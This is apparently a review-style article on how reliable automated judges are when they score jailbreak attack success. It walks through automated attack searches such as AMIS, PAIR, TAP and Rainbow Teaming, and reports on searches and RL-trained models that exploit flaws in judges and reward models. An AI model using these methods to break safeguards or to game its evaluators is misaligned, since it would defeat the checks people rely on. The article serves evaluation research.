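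Gao recommends a dedicated classifier over a prompted judge, but the comparison favors the classifier. HarmBench's developers built the validation set to check this classifier, while the prompted judges were small models running at reduced numerical precision, and Gao didn't tune their prompt. Chao and colleagues' prompted 70-billion-parameter model had a sensitivity of 94.5%, so not all prompted judges have low sensitivity.

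The ranking could also change under repeated attempts. Qwen2.5-7B misses most real successes, but if an attack succeeds on a request ten times and the misses are independent, the judge will catch at least one success 85% of the time. Its false-success rate of 0.9% would also produce far fewer spurious successes than the classifier's 16%. When a search makes many attempts, a low false-success rate usually matters more than high sensitivity.

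With the same error rates, the classifier's precision would fall from 83.5% to about 20% on an attack that truly succeeds 4% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested the same classifier on responses that another judge had already scored as successful attacks, rightly or wrongly. The researchers ran five attack methods on 100 HarmBench requests against four open-weight models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B). The methods ranged from repeating the unaltered request to searches that use a judge's scores. A fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5.

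The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid contractors to label another 4,272. The total of 6,642 matches the abstract, so the 6,442 in the introduction is probably an error. The paper reports 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, which must be reversed. The counts fit the paper's statement that human scores become less frequent toward the harmful end of the scale.

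By these labels, only about 22% of the StrongREJECT judge's "success" verdicts were right. The raters counted partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work as successes, so a stricter definition of success doesn't explain the low figure. The figure depends on how many responses came from each attack and target model, so it isn't the judge's precision on a typical evaluation.

To test four other judges, the researchers balanced the set so that each combination of attack and target model had equal numbers of successes and failures, which left 2,746 responses. Average accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing, but it varied with the attack and target model. On responses to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma.

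Moving the cut-off wouldn't have helped much. For the judge JailJudge, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the chance that a random success outscored a random failure ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks. The highest value came from an attack that doesn't use a judge's feedback, and the lowest from a version of the same attack that does. One would expect this if feedback steers a search towards responses on which judges' scores mean little, but it is one comparison on one target model.

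### What labelling only flagged responses can show

Labelling only the responses that the judge flagged as successes is an efficient way to find false successes, because people would have spent most of their time on obvious refusals if they had labelled everything. The labels give the judge's precision for each attack and target model. The flagged responses are also the ones counted in a reported success rate.

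Calculating the judge's sensitivity or false-success rate requires labels on the responses it rejected, some of which may have been real successes.

It also doesn't show that judges are close to guessing on attack responses in general, which is how the paper's title and conclusion present the result. The StrongREJECT judge would score exactly 50% on the balanced set, however accurate it is elsewhere, because it had called every response in the set a success and half of them were. Any judge with similar strengths and weaknesses would score close to that. If a judge is right on 55% of flagged responses and 99% of unflagged ones, and 4% of responses are flagged, its overall accuracy is 97%.

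Both numbers are correct. The 97% measures the judge on everything the attack produces, and the 55% on only the responses that could decide whether a request counts as broken. An attack search filters responses in much the same way the researchers did, so the 55% is a better guide to the reliability of a reported success rate than accuracy on an ordinary validation set.

The low scores also show that different judges share mistakes. The researchers measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that all the other judges got wrong. If mistakes were independent, this accuracy would have been about the same as on the full set. For three of the judges, it fell from between 51% and 59% to between 17% and 30%. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong, so a vote among them would not have fixed the problem.

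Judge errors can greatly change how attacks rank. In the paper's leading example, the attack with the highest reported success rate fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, more than any of the others. At that volume, a judge that independently mistakes 1 failed response in 10,000 for a success would produce a false success on 63% of requests.

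It is less clear that the searches got better at exploiting the judges as they went on. If they had, the judges' scores should have risen while human ratings of harmfulness stayed flat. Instead, the scores, the human ratings and the judges' accuracy all stayed roughly flat from the early stages of an attack to the late ones. A rise in scores would be hard to detect in these data, though, because the labelled responses had all passed the 0.5 cut-off already. For most of these attacks, the simpler explanation is that the judges' mistakes accumulated over many attempts.

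*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If the judge's precision is 22% and the responses are independent, ten flagged responses would include at least one real success 92% of the time. But if they all resemble the first one, the judge may have made the same mistake on all ten, so someone still has to read a few.

The researchers also offer a set of the 41 requests on which the judges did best, with an average accuracy of 70%. Success rates measured on those requests would be more trustworthy but would cover a narrower range of harms.

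### Searches that follow the score

The search in Rainbow Teaming, an automated attack system from 2024, clearly exploited the evaluator's errors. The system keeps an archive of varied attack attempts and repeatedly modifies the most promising ones. In the first version, the search maximised a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target model's response was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the developers, describes what happened in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. The search drifted into material so unlike the classifier's training data that the classifier started rating safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled up with attempts that didn't work.

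The developers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares two responses and picks the more unsafe one. Samvelyan says this was more robust, but he gives no error rates for either version. It may have helped because a comparison has no absolute scale on which a strange response can get an extreme score, but strange responses would still win if the judge were biased toward them.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the later set-up, in which Llama 2 70B makes the comparisons, and GPT-4 and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, measure the success rate. Llama Guard's scores influence which parts of the archive the search works on next, so GPT-4 is the more independent measure, although the search doesn't directly maximise either.

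In another account in the collection, a program wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required. The labelling model copied the claims in the first program's comments instead of analysing the code, so the archive looked far more diverse than it was. The researchers solved this by showing it only the code. A simple equivalent in an attack evaluation is to show the judge the original request and the response, but not the text that the attack added.

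### Predicting which mistakes a search will find

A judge can have many flaws that never affect a result because no response triggers them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaws matter. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores a model's responses and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. Their judges compare mathematics answers with reference solutions and do not assess harmful content, but the training searches for high-scoring responses, as an attack does.

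They examined 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges are known to accept sometimes. For each kind, they measured how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. The product of the two, which they call exposure, gives the rate at which the model will collect undeserved rewards at the start:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{responses per step} \times \text{share of this kind} \times \text{false-success rate on this kind}$$

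Each training step used 256 responses. If a judge accepts one kind of worthless answer 90% of the time but the model produces it in only 0.3% of responses, that kind earns about 0.7 undeserved rewards per step. A kind that the judge accepts 60% of the time and the model produces in 4% of responses earns about 6, so the model should learn to produce it first.

Lyu and colleagues ran 36 training runs with seven judges. In 12 of them, the model came to exploit a flaw, meaning that the share of wrong but accepted answers of one kind rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the judge's highest false-success rate in only 6 and was the kind the model produced most often in only 2.

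Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit a judge. Fine-tuning one judge produced a version with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the original. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, because the fine-tuned judge accepted two of the kinds of worthless output much more often. An evaluator who picks a scoring prompt by its agreement with the labels could likewise get a more accurate judge that is easier to exploit, without noticing.

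All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained model solved once or twice in eight tries. The training method compares each response with others to the same problem. If most of them fail, an undeserved reward stands out, and its effect is about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Attack search on a robust target model probably works similarly, since a false success may be the only high score the search finds.

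The researchers fine-tuned the model beforehand to produce the 14 kinds of response more often, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses were of any of these kinds. The original model also exploited nothing in the three runs without intervention. All the experiments used a single small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The study shows which of several available flaws a search will reach first, but it can't show how often a search would find one unaided.

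Evaluators could still use the method before an attack search begins. They would sample responses from the first round, sort the failures into kinds, and rank the kinds by how common each one is multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A kind of failure at the top of the ranking deserves attention even if the judge's error rate on it is moderate.

Fixing one such mistake may not be enough. In each of four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one kind of worthless answer. In two runs, they blocked the kind that the judge accepted most often, and the outcome did not change. In the other two, they blocked the kind that the model had exploited first, and the model switched to a different kind, with delays of only 10 and 20 steps in runs of 300.

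## A worked case: tuning the attack and the judge together

Most of the tuning methods described so far start from a fixed set of labelled responses. AMIS has no such set and retunes its scoring prompt while the attack search is still running, so each version of the prompt affects which responses are logged for writing the next. Koo and colleagues presented AMIS at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 and reported success rates of up to 100%. They also ran many ablations (reruns with one part removed or changed) and several cross-checks, which let us consider the strength of the attack, the benefit of tuning and the accuracy of the judge separately.

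### The tuning loop

On the attack side, a small model writes successive batches of attempts at each request, and the program keeps the ones the guiding judge scores highest.

The guiding judge is GPT-4o-mini, which scores each response from 1 to 10. A round of tuning works like this:

1. The search runs on every request with the current scoring prompt held fixed.
2. The program pools the logged responses from all the requests.
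3. GPT-4o-mini labels each response a success or a failure, using a separate yes-or-no prompt that never changes.
4. The program computes the average alignment between the graded scores and these labels.
5. GPT-4o-mini reads the scoring prompts used so far, each with its average alignment, and writes a new one for the next round.

The standard run has five rounds. The first uses a scoring prompt from an earlier attack project, and the prompt is rewritten at the end of each round. The fifth rewrite happens after the search has ended, so only four rewritten prompts affect it. There is no validation set or selection step, so each later round uses the newest scoring prompt even if an older one had better alignment.

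The yes-or-no prompt counts an attack as successful if the response contains harmful, dangerous or policy-violating content, even in fiction or with a disclaimer. It has no criterion for whether the content would be useful to an attacker. It also tells GPT-4o-mini to think step by step but output only one word, so the model can't write out its reasoning.

During tuning, GPT-4o-mini sees the attack's rewrite of each request instead of the original. This is risky because the rewrite can drift towards something harmless, and a response can then answer it fully without helping with the original request. Koo and colleagues tried showing the original request to the guiding judge, to the labelling prompt, and to both. The success rate stayed between 84% and 90% on 50 requests, a difference of three requests. The choice therefore made little difference to the search, but the labels could still be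 wrong in all four versions.

The same model and the same yes-or-no prompt also produced the headline success rates. GPT-4o-mini is therefore the guiding judge, labeller, rewriting model and reporting judge, as well as one of the five target models.

### The headline success rates

The main results on 50 AdvBench requests are below. The StrongREJECT column gives the average score, from 0 to 1, on a rubric that the tuning did not use. The last column gives the highest success rate among five rival attacks.

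| Target model | AMIS success rate | AMIS StrongREJECT score | Best rival's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0.84 | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 0.87 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.87 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88% | 0.42 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0.70 | 38% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are not evidence about current ones. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3.5 Haiku in February 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4 in June, so outside researchers can no longer repeat the Claude experiments through its API.

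The success rate follows the any-of-$N$ rule. With 10 starting attempts and 25 batches of five, AMIS makes about 135 attempts per request. At that number, a judge with a false-success rate of 1% and independent errors would produce at least one false success on 74% of requests.

Making many attempts was not enough to produce such high rates in these experiments. Koo and colleagues ran a reimplementation of Rainbow Teaming against Claude 3.5 Haiku for up to 500 iterations per request, but its success rate reached only 38%, and its average StrongREJECT score was 0.03. If both measures describe the same responses, most of the 19 requests counted as broken got answers that scored near zero on the StrongREJECT rubric. The yes-or-no prompt and the rubric can therefore give very different results, although the gap was much smaller for AMIS.

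The size of AMIS's lead depends on how long the competing attacks run. PAIR, an older automated search, succeeded on 28% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4 in the main results. When Koo and colleagues let it run for more iterations to compare costs, it reached 94%. AMIS reached 100% at about $1.96 per request and was ahead for nearly all of the run, so it is the more efficient search. But the longer PAIR run reduced the gap from 72 percentage points to six, or three requests. Koo and colleagues don't report a StrongREJECT score for that run, so its extra successes may have been less useful than AMIS's.

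### What tuning added to the search

The ablations all use Claude 3.5 Haiku and, with few exceptions, the 50 AdvBench requests, so one request changes the success rate by two percentage points. The most direct test compares two 25-iteration searches, one that keeps the original scoring prompt throughout and one that retunes it between rounds. The search with the fixed prompt had a success rate of 86% and a StrongREJECT score of 0.28. Retuning raised these to 88% and 0.42.

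The paper contains four more comparisons of this kind, though it spreads them over several experiments:

| Search | Fixed scoring prompt | Tuned scoring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86%, 0.28 | 88%, 0.42 |
| Longer search | 92%, 0.59 | 96%, 0.73 |
| A different attack, scored 1 to 5 | 58%, 0.40 | 60%, 0.42 |
| The same different attack, scored 1 to 10 | 54%, 0.33 | 58%, 0.38 |
| Standard, starting from a yes-or-no prompt | 80%, 0.41 | 74%, 0.40 |

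In the first four rows, tuning does better on both measures, but its lead in success rate is only one or two requests. In the last row, the tuned search succeeded on three fewer requests. None of these differences in success rate is statistically significant by McNemar's test.

The StrongREJECT gains are better evidence. If every response scored either 0 or 1, the most variable case, a gain of 0.14 on 50 requests would be about 1.5 standard errors. Real scores vary less, and a gain of this size appeared in both the standard and the longer search. Tuning probably led the search to somewhat more useful responses.

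Searching for longer helped more. With the fixed scoring prompt, going from about 135 attempts per request to 510 raised the StrongREJECT score from 0.28 to 0.59, more than twice the gain from tuning. The longer search with an untuned prompt also beat the standard search with a tuned one on both measures. (It kept more attempts between iterations as well as making more of them, so the number of attempts may not account for the whole gain.)

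An untuned yes-or-no guiding score got a StrongREJECT score of 0.41, almost the same as the tuned 1-to-10 prompt's 0.42, although the yes-or-no search broke four fewer requests. Much of the StrongREJECT gain from tuning may therefore come from correcting a weakness in the original 1-to-10 prompt that a different untuned prompt could also have avoided.

**Noise between runs.** Koo and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, either in the paper or on their project page. The model that writes the attack attempts and the one that rewrites the scoring prompt both sample at a temperature of 1.0, so a second run would take a different course. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives an idea of how much runs can differ. It ran one attack search three times against the same undefended model, changing only the random seed. The lists of requests that each run had broken had an average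 correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical lists. When one run's responses were graded twice, the two sets of verdicts correlated at 0.93, so most of the variation came from the search.

If two AMIS runs each succeeded on around 87% of the 50 requests, and their results on each request correlated at 0.62, they would disagree on about four requests. The difference between their success rates would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points, twice the gain from tuning. This is only a rough guide, because AMIS is a different attack on a different model.

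Two results in the paper hint at the same conclusion. In one ablation, Koo and colleagues scored alignment from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. This doesn't change how the scoring prompts rank, yet the success rate fell from 88% to 80% while the StrongREJECT score rose from 0.42 to 0.45. In another experiment, they reran one selected attempt per request on the model it came from. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this worked on 90% of requests, one request more than the whole search had in the main results.

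AMIS normally starts each round from the best attack attempts of the previous one. When Koo and colleagues restarted the search from scratch in every round but kept tuning the scoring prompt, the success rate was 80% and the StrongREJECT score was 0.28, no better than with the fixed prompt on either measure. Tuning may still be useful, because restarting also replaces one search of 25 iterations with five short ones, which could lower the scores by itself. They did not test restarts with a fixed scoring prompt, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the restarts.

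**The labels used for tuning.** Tuning on the labelled failures alone gave 86% and 0.43, about the same as tuning on both classes. This is odd, because a judge that gives every response a 1 has perfect alignment on failures, so tuning did not reward prompts for recognising successes. Tuning on successes alone, where a judge that always answers 10 would be perfect, gave 80% and 0.38.

The choice of rewriting model made little difference either. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 8B left the success rate at 88% and raised the StrongREJECT score to 0.47. Tuning on each request's log separately, instead of pooling the logs, gave a success rate of 84% (two fewer successful requests) and a StrongREJECT score of 0.35.

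One possible explanation is that new wording helps the search whether or not the judge has become more accurate. Each version of the scoring prompt favours slightly different attempts, which could keep the search from getting stuck on one kind. Shuffling the alignment scores shown to the rewriting model with each scoring prompt would test this. If the search did equally well, the labels would not be contributing anything. Koo and colleagues ran no such control, so their statement that each component "contributes critically" is too strong for the scoring prompt. The paper offers modest evidence that changing the scoring prompt between rounds leads to more useful responses, but hardly any evidence that matching the labels is the reason.

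### Regrading with an unseen prompt

Grading the results with the same prompt that had supplied the tuning labels might have favoured AMIS, so Koo and colleagues regraded all the attacks with HarmBench's yes-or-no prompt, which the search had not used. On AdvBench, AMIS's success rate fell from 88% to 72% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 100% to 94% on Claude Sonnet 4, but it was still the highest on all five targets. Rival attacks' success rates often fell too. TAP, another automated search, dropped from 74% to 46% on GPT-4o.

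On the 100 requests of JBB-Behaviors, AMIS also stayed first on all five targets, and its rates on the two Claude models did not change. But its lead on Claude 3.5 Haiku shrank from 11 requests to 4 because regrading raised the rate of PAP, a rival attack, from 67% to 74%.

The average change across the five targets, calculated from the paper's figures, differs a good deal between attacks:

| Attack | Change on AdvBench, in points | Change on JBB-Behaviors, in points |
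|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered requests) | +1.2 | +4.8 |
| AMIS | −5.2 | −1.0 |
| PAIR | −8.4 | −3.8 |
| TAP | −10.4 | −5.2 |
| PAP | −3.2 | +7.6 |
| SeqAR | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | +2.4 | +3.0 |

The HarmBench prompt raised the success rate for unaltered requests on both datasets, so it is not simply stricter. But it lowered the rates of AMIS, PAIR and TAP on both, and GPT-4o-mini had guided all three searches. A guided search would produce this pattern if it collected responses that its judge overrates. Alternatively, the HarmBench prompt may apply a different success criterion, and these searches may drift further from the original request than the other attacks do. Human labels would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

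AMIS lost less than PAIR or TAP on both datasets, so tuning the scoring prompt to agree with the yes-or-no prompt doesn't seem to have made AMIS more dependent on that prompt than an ordinary guided search is.

The regrading changed only the prompt. GPT-4o-mini still did the grading, so any kind of response that it wrongly scores as a success under both prompts would still be counted as one.

### Swapping the judge model

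In another set of experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Koo and colleagues did change the model. They tried seven combinations of guiding judge and reporting judge, which gave these success rates:

| Guiding judge | Reported by GPT-4o-mini | Reported by Llama 3.1 8B | Reported by Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 86% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 70% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84% | not tested | 74% |

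Success rates were lower when the same model guided the search and reported the result. With Llama as the reporting judge, a search guided by GPT-4o-mini scored 86% and one guided by Llama itself scored 70%. With Claude as the reporting judge, the figures were 80% and 74%. This suggests that the search did not mainly exploit quirks of the reporting judge, since that should have made success rates higher when one model did both jobs.

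This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the attack is strong and that the choice of guiding judge matters. Compared with using GPT-4o-mini as both the guiding and the reporting judge, replacing the guiding judge lowered the reported result by up to 16 points, and replacing the reporting judge lowered it by up to 8.

Each cell comes from one run on 50 requests, so these experiments could easily miss a bonus of several points for using the same model twice. The StrongREJECT scores also change slightly when only the reporting judge changes, which suggests that the models were not all grading the same responses. If all three models overrate the same kind of response, swapping them won't reveal it. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also the target, so when it is a judge, it grades its own responses.

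Koo and colleagues point out that even the lowest rates are far above the best rival's 46%, and they conclude that AMIS "does not depend on a specific judge model". But the 46% was measured with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and they did not regrade the rivals with Llama or Claude, so the comparison mixes rates from different reporting judges.

They also use AMIS to rank the target models, and find Claude Sonnet 4 easier to break than the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. Regrading with the HarmBench prompt gave the same order, but the gap depends on the length of the search, since the longer search raised the attack success rate on Haiku to 96%. A different judge model might also change the order. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier attack for which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking.

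### Moving the scoring prompt to another dataset

Koo and colleagues tested whether the tuned prompts had overfitted to one set of requests by tuning a prompt on one dataset and using it unchanged on the other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the target. A prompt tuned on JBB-Behaviors got 86% on AdvBench, compared with 88% for one tuned on AdvBench itself, and both had a StrongREJECT score of 0.42. A prompt tuned on AdvBench got 87% on JBB-Behaviors, compared with 78% for one tuned there.

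The results make it unlikely that the prompts contain rules that work only for particular requests. The untuned prompt also got 86% on AdvBench, so the success rate alone doesn't show that any benefit of tuning carried over. The StrongREJECT score is stronger evidence, because the untuned prompt scored only 0.28.

The nine-request gain on JBB-Behaviors is harder to interpret. Koo and colleagues suggest that AdvBench's short, direct requests give a cleaner signal for tuning. Having a finished prompt from the first round instead of four successive drafts may also help, or the difference may be noise. There is no JBB-Behaviors result for the untuned prompt to use as a comparison.

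The two datasets also share some requests. More importantly, the labelling model, the target model and the attack stayed the same. A scoring prompt that had overfit to how GPT-4o-mini labels answers, or to how Claude 3.5 Haiku phrases them, would transfer just as well.

### Whether the judge became more accurate

Koo and colleagues say in their ICLR abstract that AMIS produces "more calibrated scoring signals". Their evidence comes from runs of ten rounds against three targets. Average alignment on labelled successes rose steadily, while alignment on labelled failures stayed about level after a small shift at the first rewrite. The share of labelled successes that scored 4 or lower fell after the first round.

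However, each round's figures come from a different log. As the search improves, its successful responses may become more blatantly harmful, and the original scoring prompt might have scored those highly too. Better alignment also only means that the scores agree more closely with GPT-4o-mini's own yes-or-no verdicts, including the wrong ones. The alignment measure rewards extreme scores rather than calibrated ones.

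The rewritten prompts don't seem to draw on the judge's mistakes, as expected, because the rewriting model isn't told which responses the judge scored wrongly. The first three keep the original's three scoring bands (2 to 5, 5 to 8.5, and above 8.5) and mostly change the judge's job title and the adjectives. The optimised prompt that the paper presents does change the bands, and it describes more clearly what belongs in each.

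The prompt's wording had not settled by the ninth rewrite, although Koo and colleagues say that it converges quickly, because the first rewrite changes the most. They measured the overlap between successive prompts with ROUGE-L, which is 1 for identical texts. The overlap was 0.29 for the first rewrite and 0.46 for the second, rose to 0.61 for the seventh, and was back to 0.47 for the ninth. The ninth rewrite changed the wording about as much as the second did.

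They also print two harmless responses that the yes-or-no prompt correctly labelled as failures but the tuned scoring prompt scored very high (for example, 9). They attribute such mistakes to surface features like alarming vocabulary and a step-by-step layout. They consider this trade-off acceptable in many safety-critical settings because a judge that errs towards high scores is less likely to miss harmful material.

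That reasoning suits a filter that blocks dangerous output, but not a judge that guides an attack, because a harmless response scored 9 will displace a partly successful one scored 6. These two mistakes did not inflate the reported success rate, since the yes-or-no prompt rejected both responses. The paper doesn't report how common such cases are, so we can't use them to estimate the tuned prompt's false-success rate.

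Other studies don't settle how far to trust GPT-4o-mini's yes-or-no labels. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared its labels with human ones on 200 responses, half of which it had called unsafe. It agreed with the humans on 93%, more than any of the three other judges tested. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were harmful responses it had called safe, and one was a safe response it had called unsafe. If it made errors in the same pattern in AMIS, the reported success rates would be slightly too low.

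*ATTCK-R* (2026), which tests attacks spread over a whole conversation, found GPT-4o-mini much less reliable. On 300 conversations with human labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 66%, compared with 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. The study therefore used GPT-OSS-20B as its judge, both to guide the attack and to report the result. Both studies used different prompts and responses than AMIS did, so neither error rate applies to it.

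The StrongREJECT scores suggest that the labels may be less reliable for some targets than for others. On GPT-4o, AMIS had a success rate of 100% and an average score of 0.87. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 88% and 0.42, so the average score per counted success was at most about 0.48. Many of the successes on Haiku were probably partial or vague. Regrading with the HarmBench prompt also lowered AMIS's AdvBench success rate more on Haiku than on any other target.

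Human labels could show how large the problem is, but the AMIS paper has none. A check like the one by Timm and colleagues can also show where a judge fails. Their automated judge missed 33% of the real successes on biology requests but only 11.4% on cybersecurity requests. Its overall agreement of 89% would have hidden this difference. There is no direct evidence that tuning made the AMIS judge more accurate, or that it was accurate to begin with.

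Koo and colleagues list their reliance on a model as the judge among the paper's limitations, and suggest that future work use several judges or involve people. People could also label a sample of the saved responses from the existing results, which wouldn't require access to the retired Claude models. Koo and colleagues would probably have to arrange this themselves, because they have withheld any prompts and responses that others could directly misuse.

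## Separating a better judge from a better attack

Researchers often introduce a new attack and a new scoring prompt together, so a higher success rate could come from either. Kaur (2026) states in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on the target model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the sampling protocol and the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do). Changing the scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

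Evaluators can separate the judge's contribution from the attack's by saving the responses from both attacks and grading each set with the old judge, the new judge and a reference grader that was not used in the tuning or the search.

### Grading both attacks with every judge

The success rates below are invented. Each attack produced one final response to each of the same 100 requests. The old judge guided the old attack, and the new judge guided the new attack.

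| | Old judge | New judge | Reference grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack | 40% | 52% | 38% |
| New attack | 46% | 70% | 44% |

Rates in the same row come from the same saved responses, so they differ only because of the grader, while rates in the same column differ only because of the responses.

The old attack's published success rate is 40%, and the new attack reaches 70% under the new judge, a gain of 30 points. But regrading the old attack's same responses with the new judge raises its rate to 52%, so 12 of the 30 points come from the judge. The other 18 seem to come from the attack, but the gain is only 6 points under the reference grader.

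The split between 12 and 18 also depends on which change is made first. Changing the attack first, with the old judge still grading, raises the rate from 40% to 46%. Changing the judge then raises it to 70%. In that order, the attack accounts for 6 points and the judge for 24.

The two orders disagree because the new judge adds 24 points to the new attack's rate but only 12 to the old attack's. Statisticians call the extra 12 points an interaction. If $R_{aj}$ is the success rate for attack $a$ under judge $j$, with 0 for old and 1 for new, the whole gain is

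$$R_{11}-R_{00} = \underbrace{(R_{01}-R_{00})}_{\text{judge: }12} + \underbrace{(R_{10}-R_{00})}_{\text{attack: }6} + \underbrace{(R_{11}-R_{10}-R_{01}+R_{00})}_{\text{interaction: }12}$$

Splitting the interaction equally would credit the attack with 12 points, twice its gain under the reference grader. Arithmetic alone can't determine the correct split, because the new attack may produce real successes that only the new judge detects, or failures that only the new judge scores as successes.

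The reference grader can distinguish these explanations. It found 44 real successes among the new attack's responses, so at least 26 of the new judge's 70 "success" verdicts were wrong. If the new judge correctly identifies 95% of real successes for both attacks, its false-success rate is about 26% on the old attack's responses and 50% on the new attack's. An attack search would produce this pattern if it selected for responses that its guiding judge wrongly scored as successes.

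Interactions between judge and attack can be much larger in practice. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, switching from the fine-tuned classifier to the StrongREJECT rubric cut one attack's success rate by 60 points and raised another's from 0% to 37.3%. Neither judge is consistently stricter, so no fixed adjustment would convert one judge's success rates into the other's.

Evaluators need to save every response, including those the old judge rejected. If they save only the response the old judge scored highest for each request, the new judge can't select a different one, and the comparison misses part of the new judge's effect.

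Early stopping can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Suppose a search stops at the third attempt because its judge wrongly marks it as a success, when the eighth attempt would have succeeded. The reference grader will count that request as a failure. This most affects the attack with the more error-prone judge, which in the invented example is probably the new one. Running every search to its full number of attempts avoids this.

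Two graders can report similar success rates and still disagree about individual responses. The old judge's 40% is close to the reference grader's 38%, but for every 100 responses, the old judge could have counted 12 false successes and missed 10 real ones. Evaluators should compare the verdicts response by response. If having people grade every response costs too much, raters can label a random sample from each attack, including responses that the judges rejected, without knowing which attack produced them.

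Regrading also doesn't show why the new attack is stronger. Its 6-point gain under the reference grader could come from the new judge guiding the search better or from other changes to the search. To find out, evaluators have to rerun the new attack with the old judge guiding it, as the AMIS ablations did for the scoring prompt, and grade the results with the reference grader.

### When success rates are comparable

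Chouldechova and colleagues treat comparisons of this kind as a measurement problem. Scores of 65% for one attack and 40% for another summarize two sets of verdicts, but calling the first attack better is a claim about how both would perform on a wider population of requests, under a particular definition of success.

To make that claim precise, they define a threat model with three parts: a success criterion, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker can access. These parts and a rule for combining attempts determine a true probability of success, which an ASR estimates. The judge stands in for the success criterion, and the test requests stand in for the distribution.

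They argue that two success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions:

- **Conceptual coherence.** The two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients it had.
- **Measurement validity.** Each success rate must accurately measure its own underlying probability.

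The 40% and 70% in the invented example could fail either condition. If the old judge counts only usable instructions and the new one counts any willingness to help, the rates measure different things. If both judges are meant to apply the same criterion but make different mistakes, the rates measure the same thing with different errors. Grading both attacks with the new judge removes the difference in criteria but not the difference in errors.

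#### The experiment on 100 requests

In their main experiment, which concerns coherence, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct dataset to Llama 2 Chat models. An earlier study had tried 49 settings for how the model samples its words and reported that some made it much more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to every request under each setting so that they could compare the settings using one response per request and using many.

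For the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate from one response stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the any-of-49 rate rose as sampling became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to some that had almost never succeeded.

This effect can be large. Suppose that under one setting, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. Under a more random setting, 15 always succeed and the other 85 succeed 6% of the time. With one response per request, the success rate is about 20% under both settings, but the any-of-49 rate is 20% under the first and 96% under the second. Evaluators should therefore compare attacks at an equal number of attempts and also report the one-attempt rate.

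In the same experiment, the success rate rose only modestly when the judge, instead of a similarly trained scoring model, chose the response it would grade. Having a reference grader assess the responses each model selected could show whether the two models shared mistakes.

#### Judges that err more on one side

A judge can create an apparent difference between two otherwise equal models or attacks by making different mistakes on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two target models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but its verdicts give success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

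Those figures follow if the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on one model, but 76% and 84% on the other. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it averages sensitivity and specificity. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and it could easily reverse a smaller real difference between the models.

They point to several cases where this probably happened. In one study, two judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake on other models. Another judge counted responses as successes when they contained only a marker for unknown text or the end of a message. An attack that produces more such responses will look stronger under that judge.

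Chouldechova and colleagues also reinterpret a finding from HarmBench, which reported that success rates fell as the target model wrote longer responses and recommended a standard length. Adding text to the end of a harmful response shouldn't normally make it harmless, so it's more likely that the judge's error rate changes with length. A standard length would make the comparison more consistent, but the judge might still make more mistakes on one model than on another. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target model and each attack.

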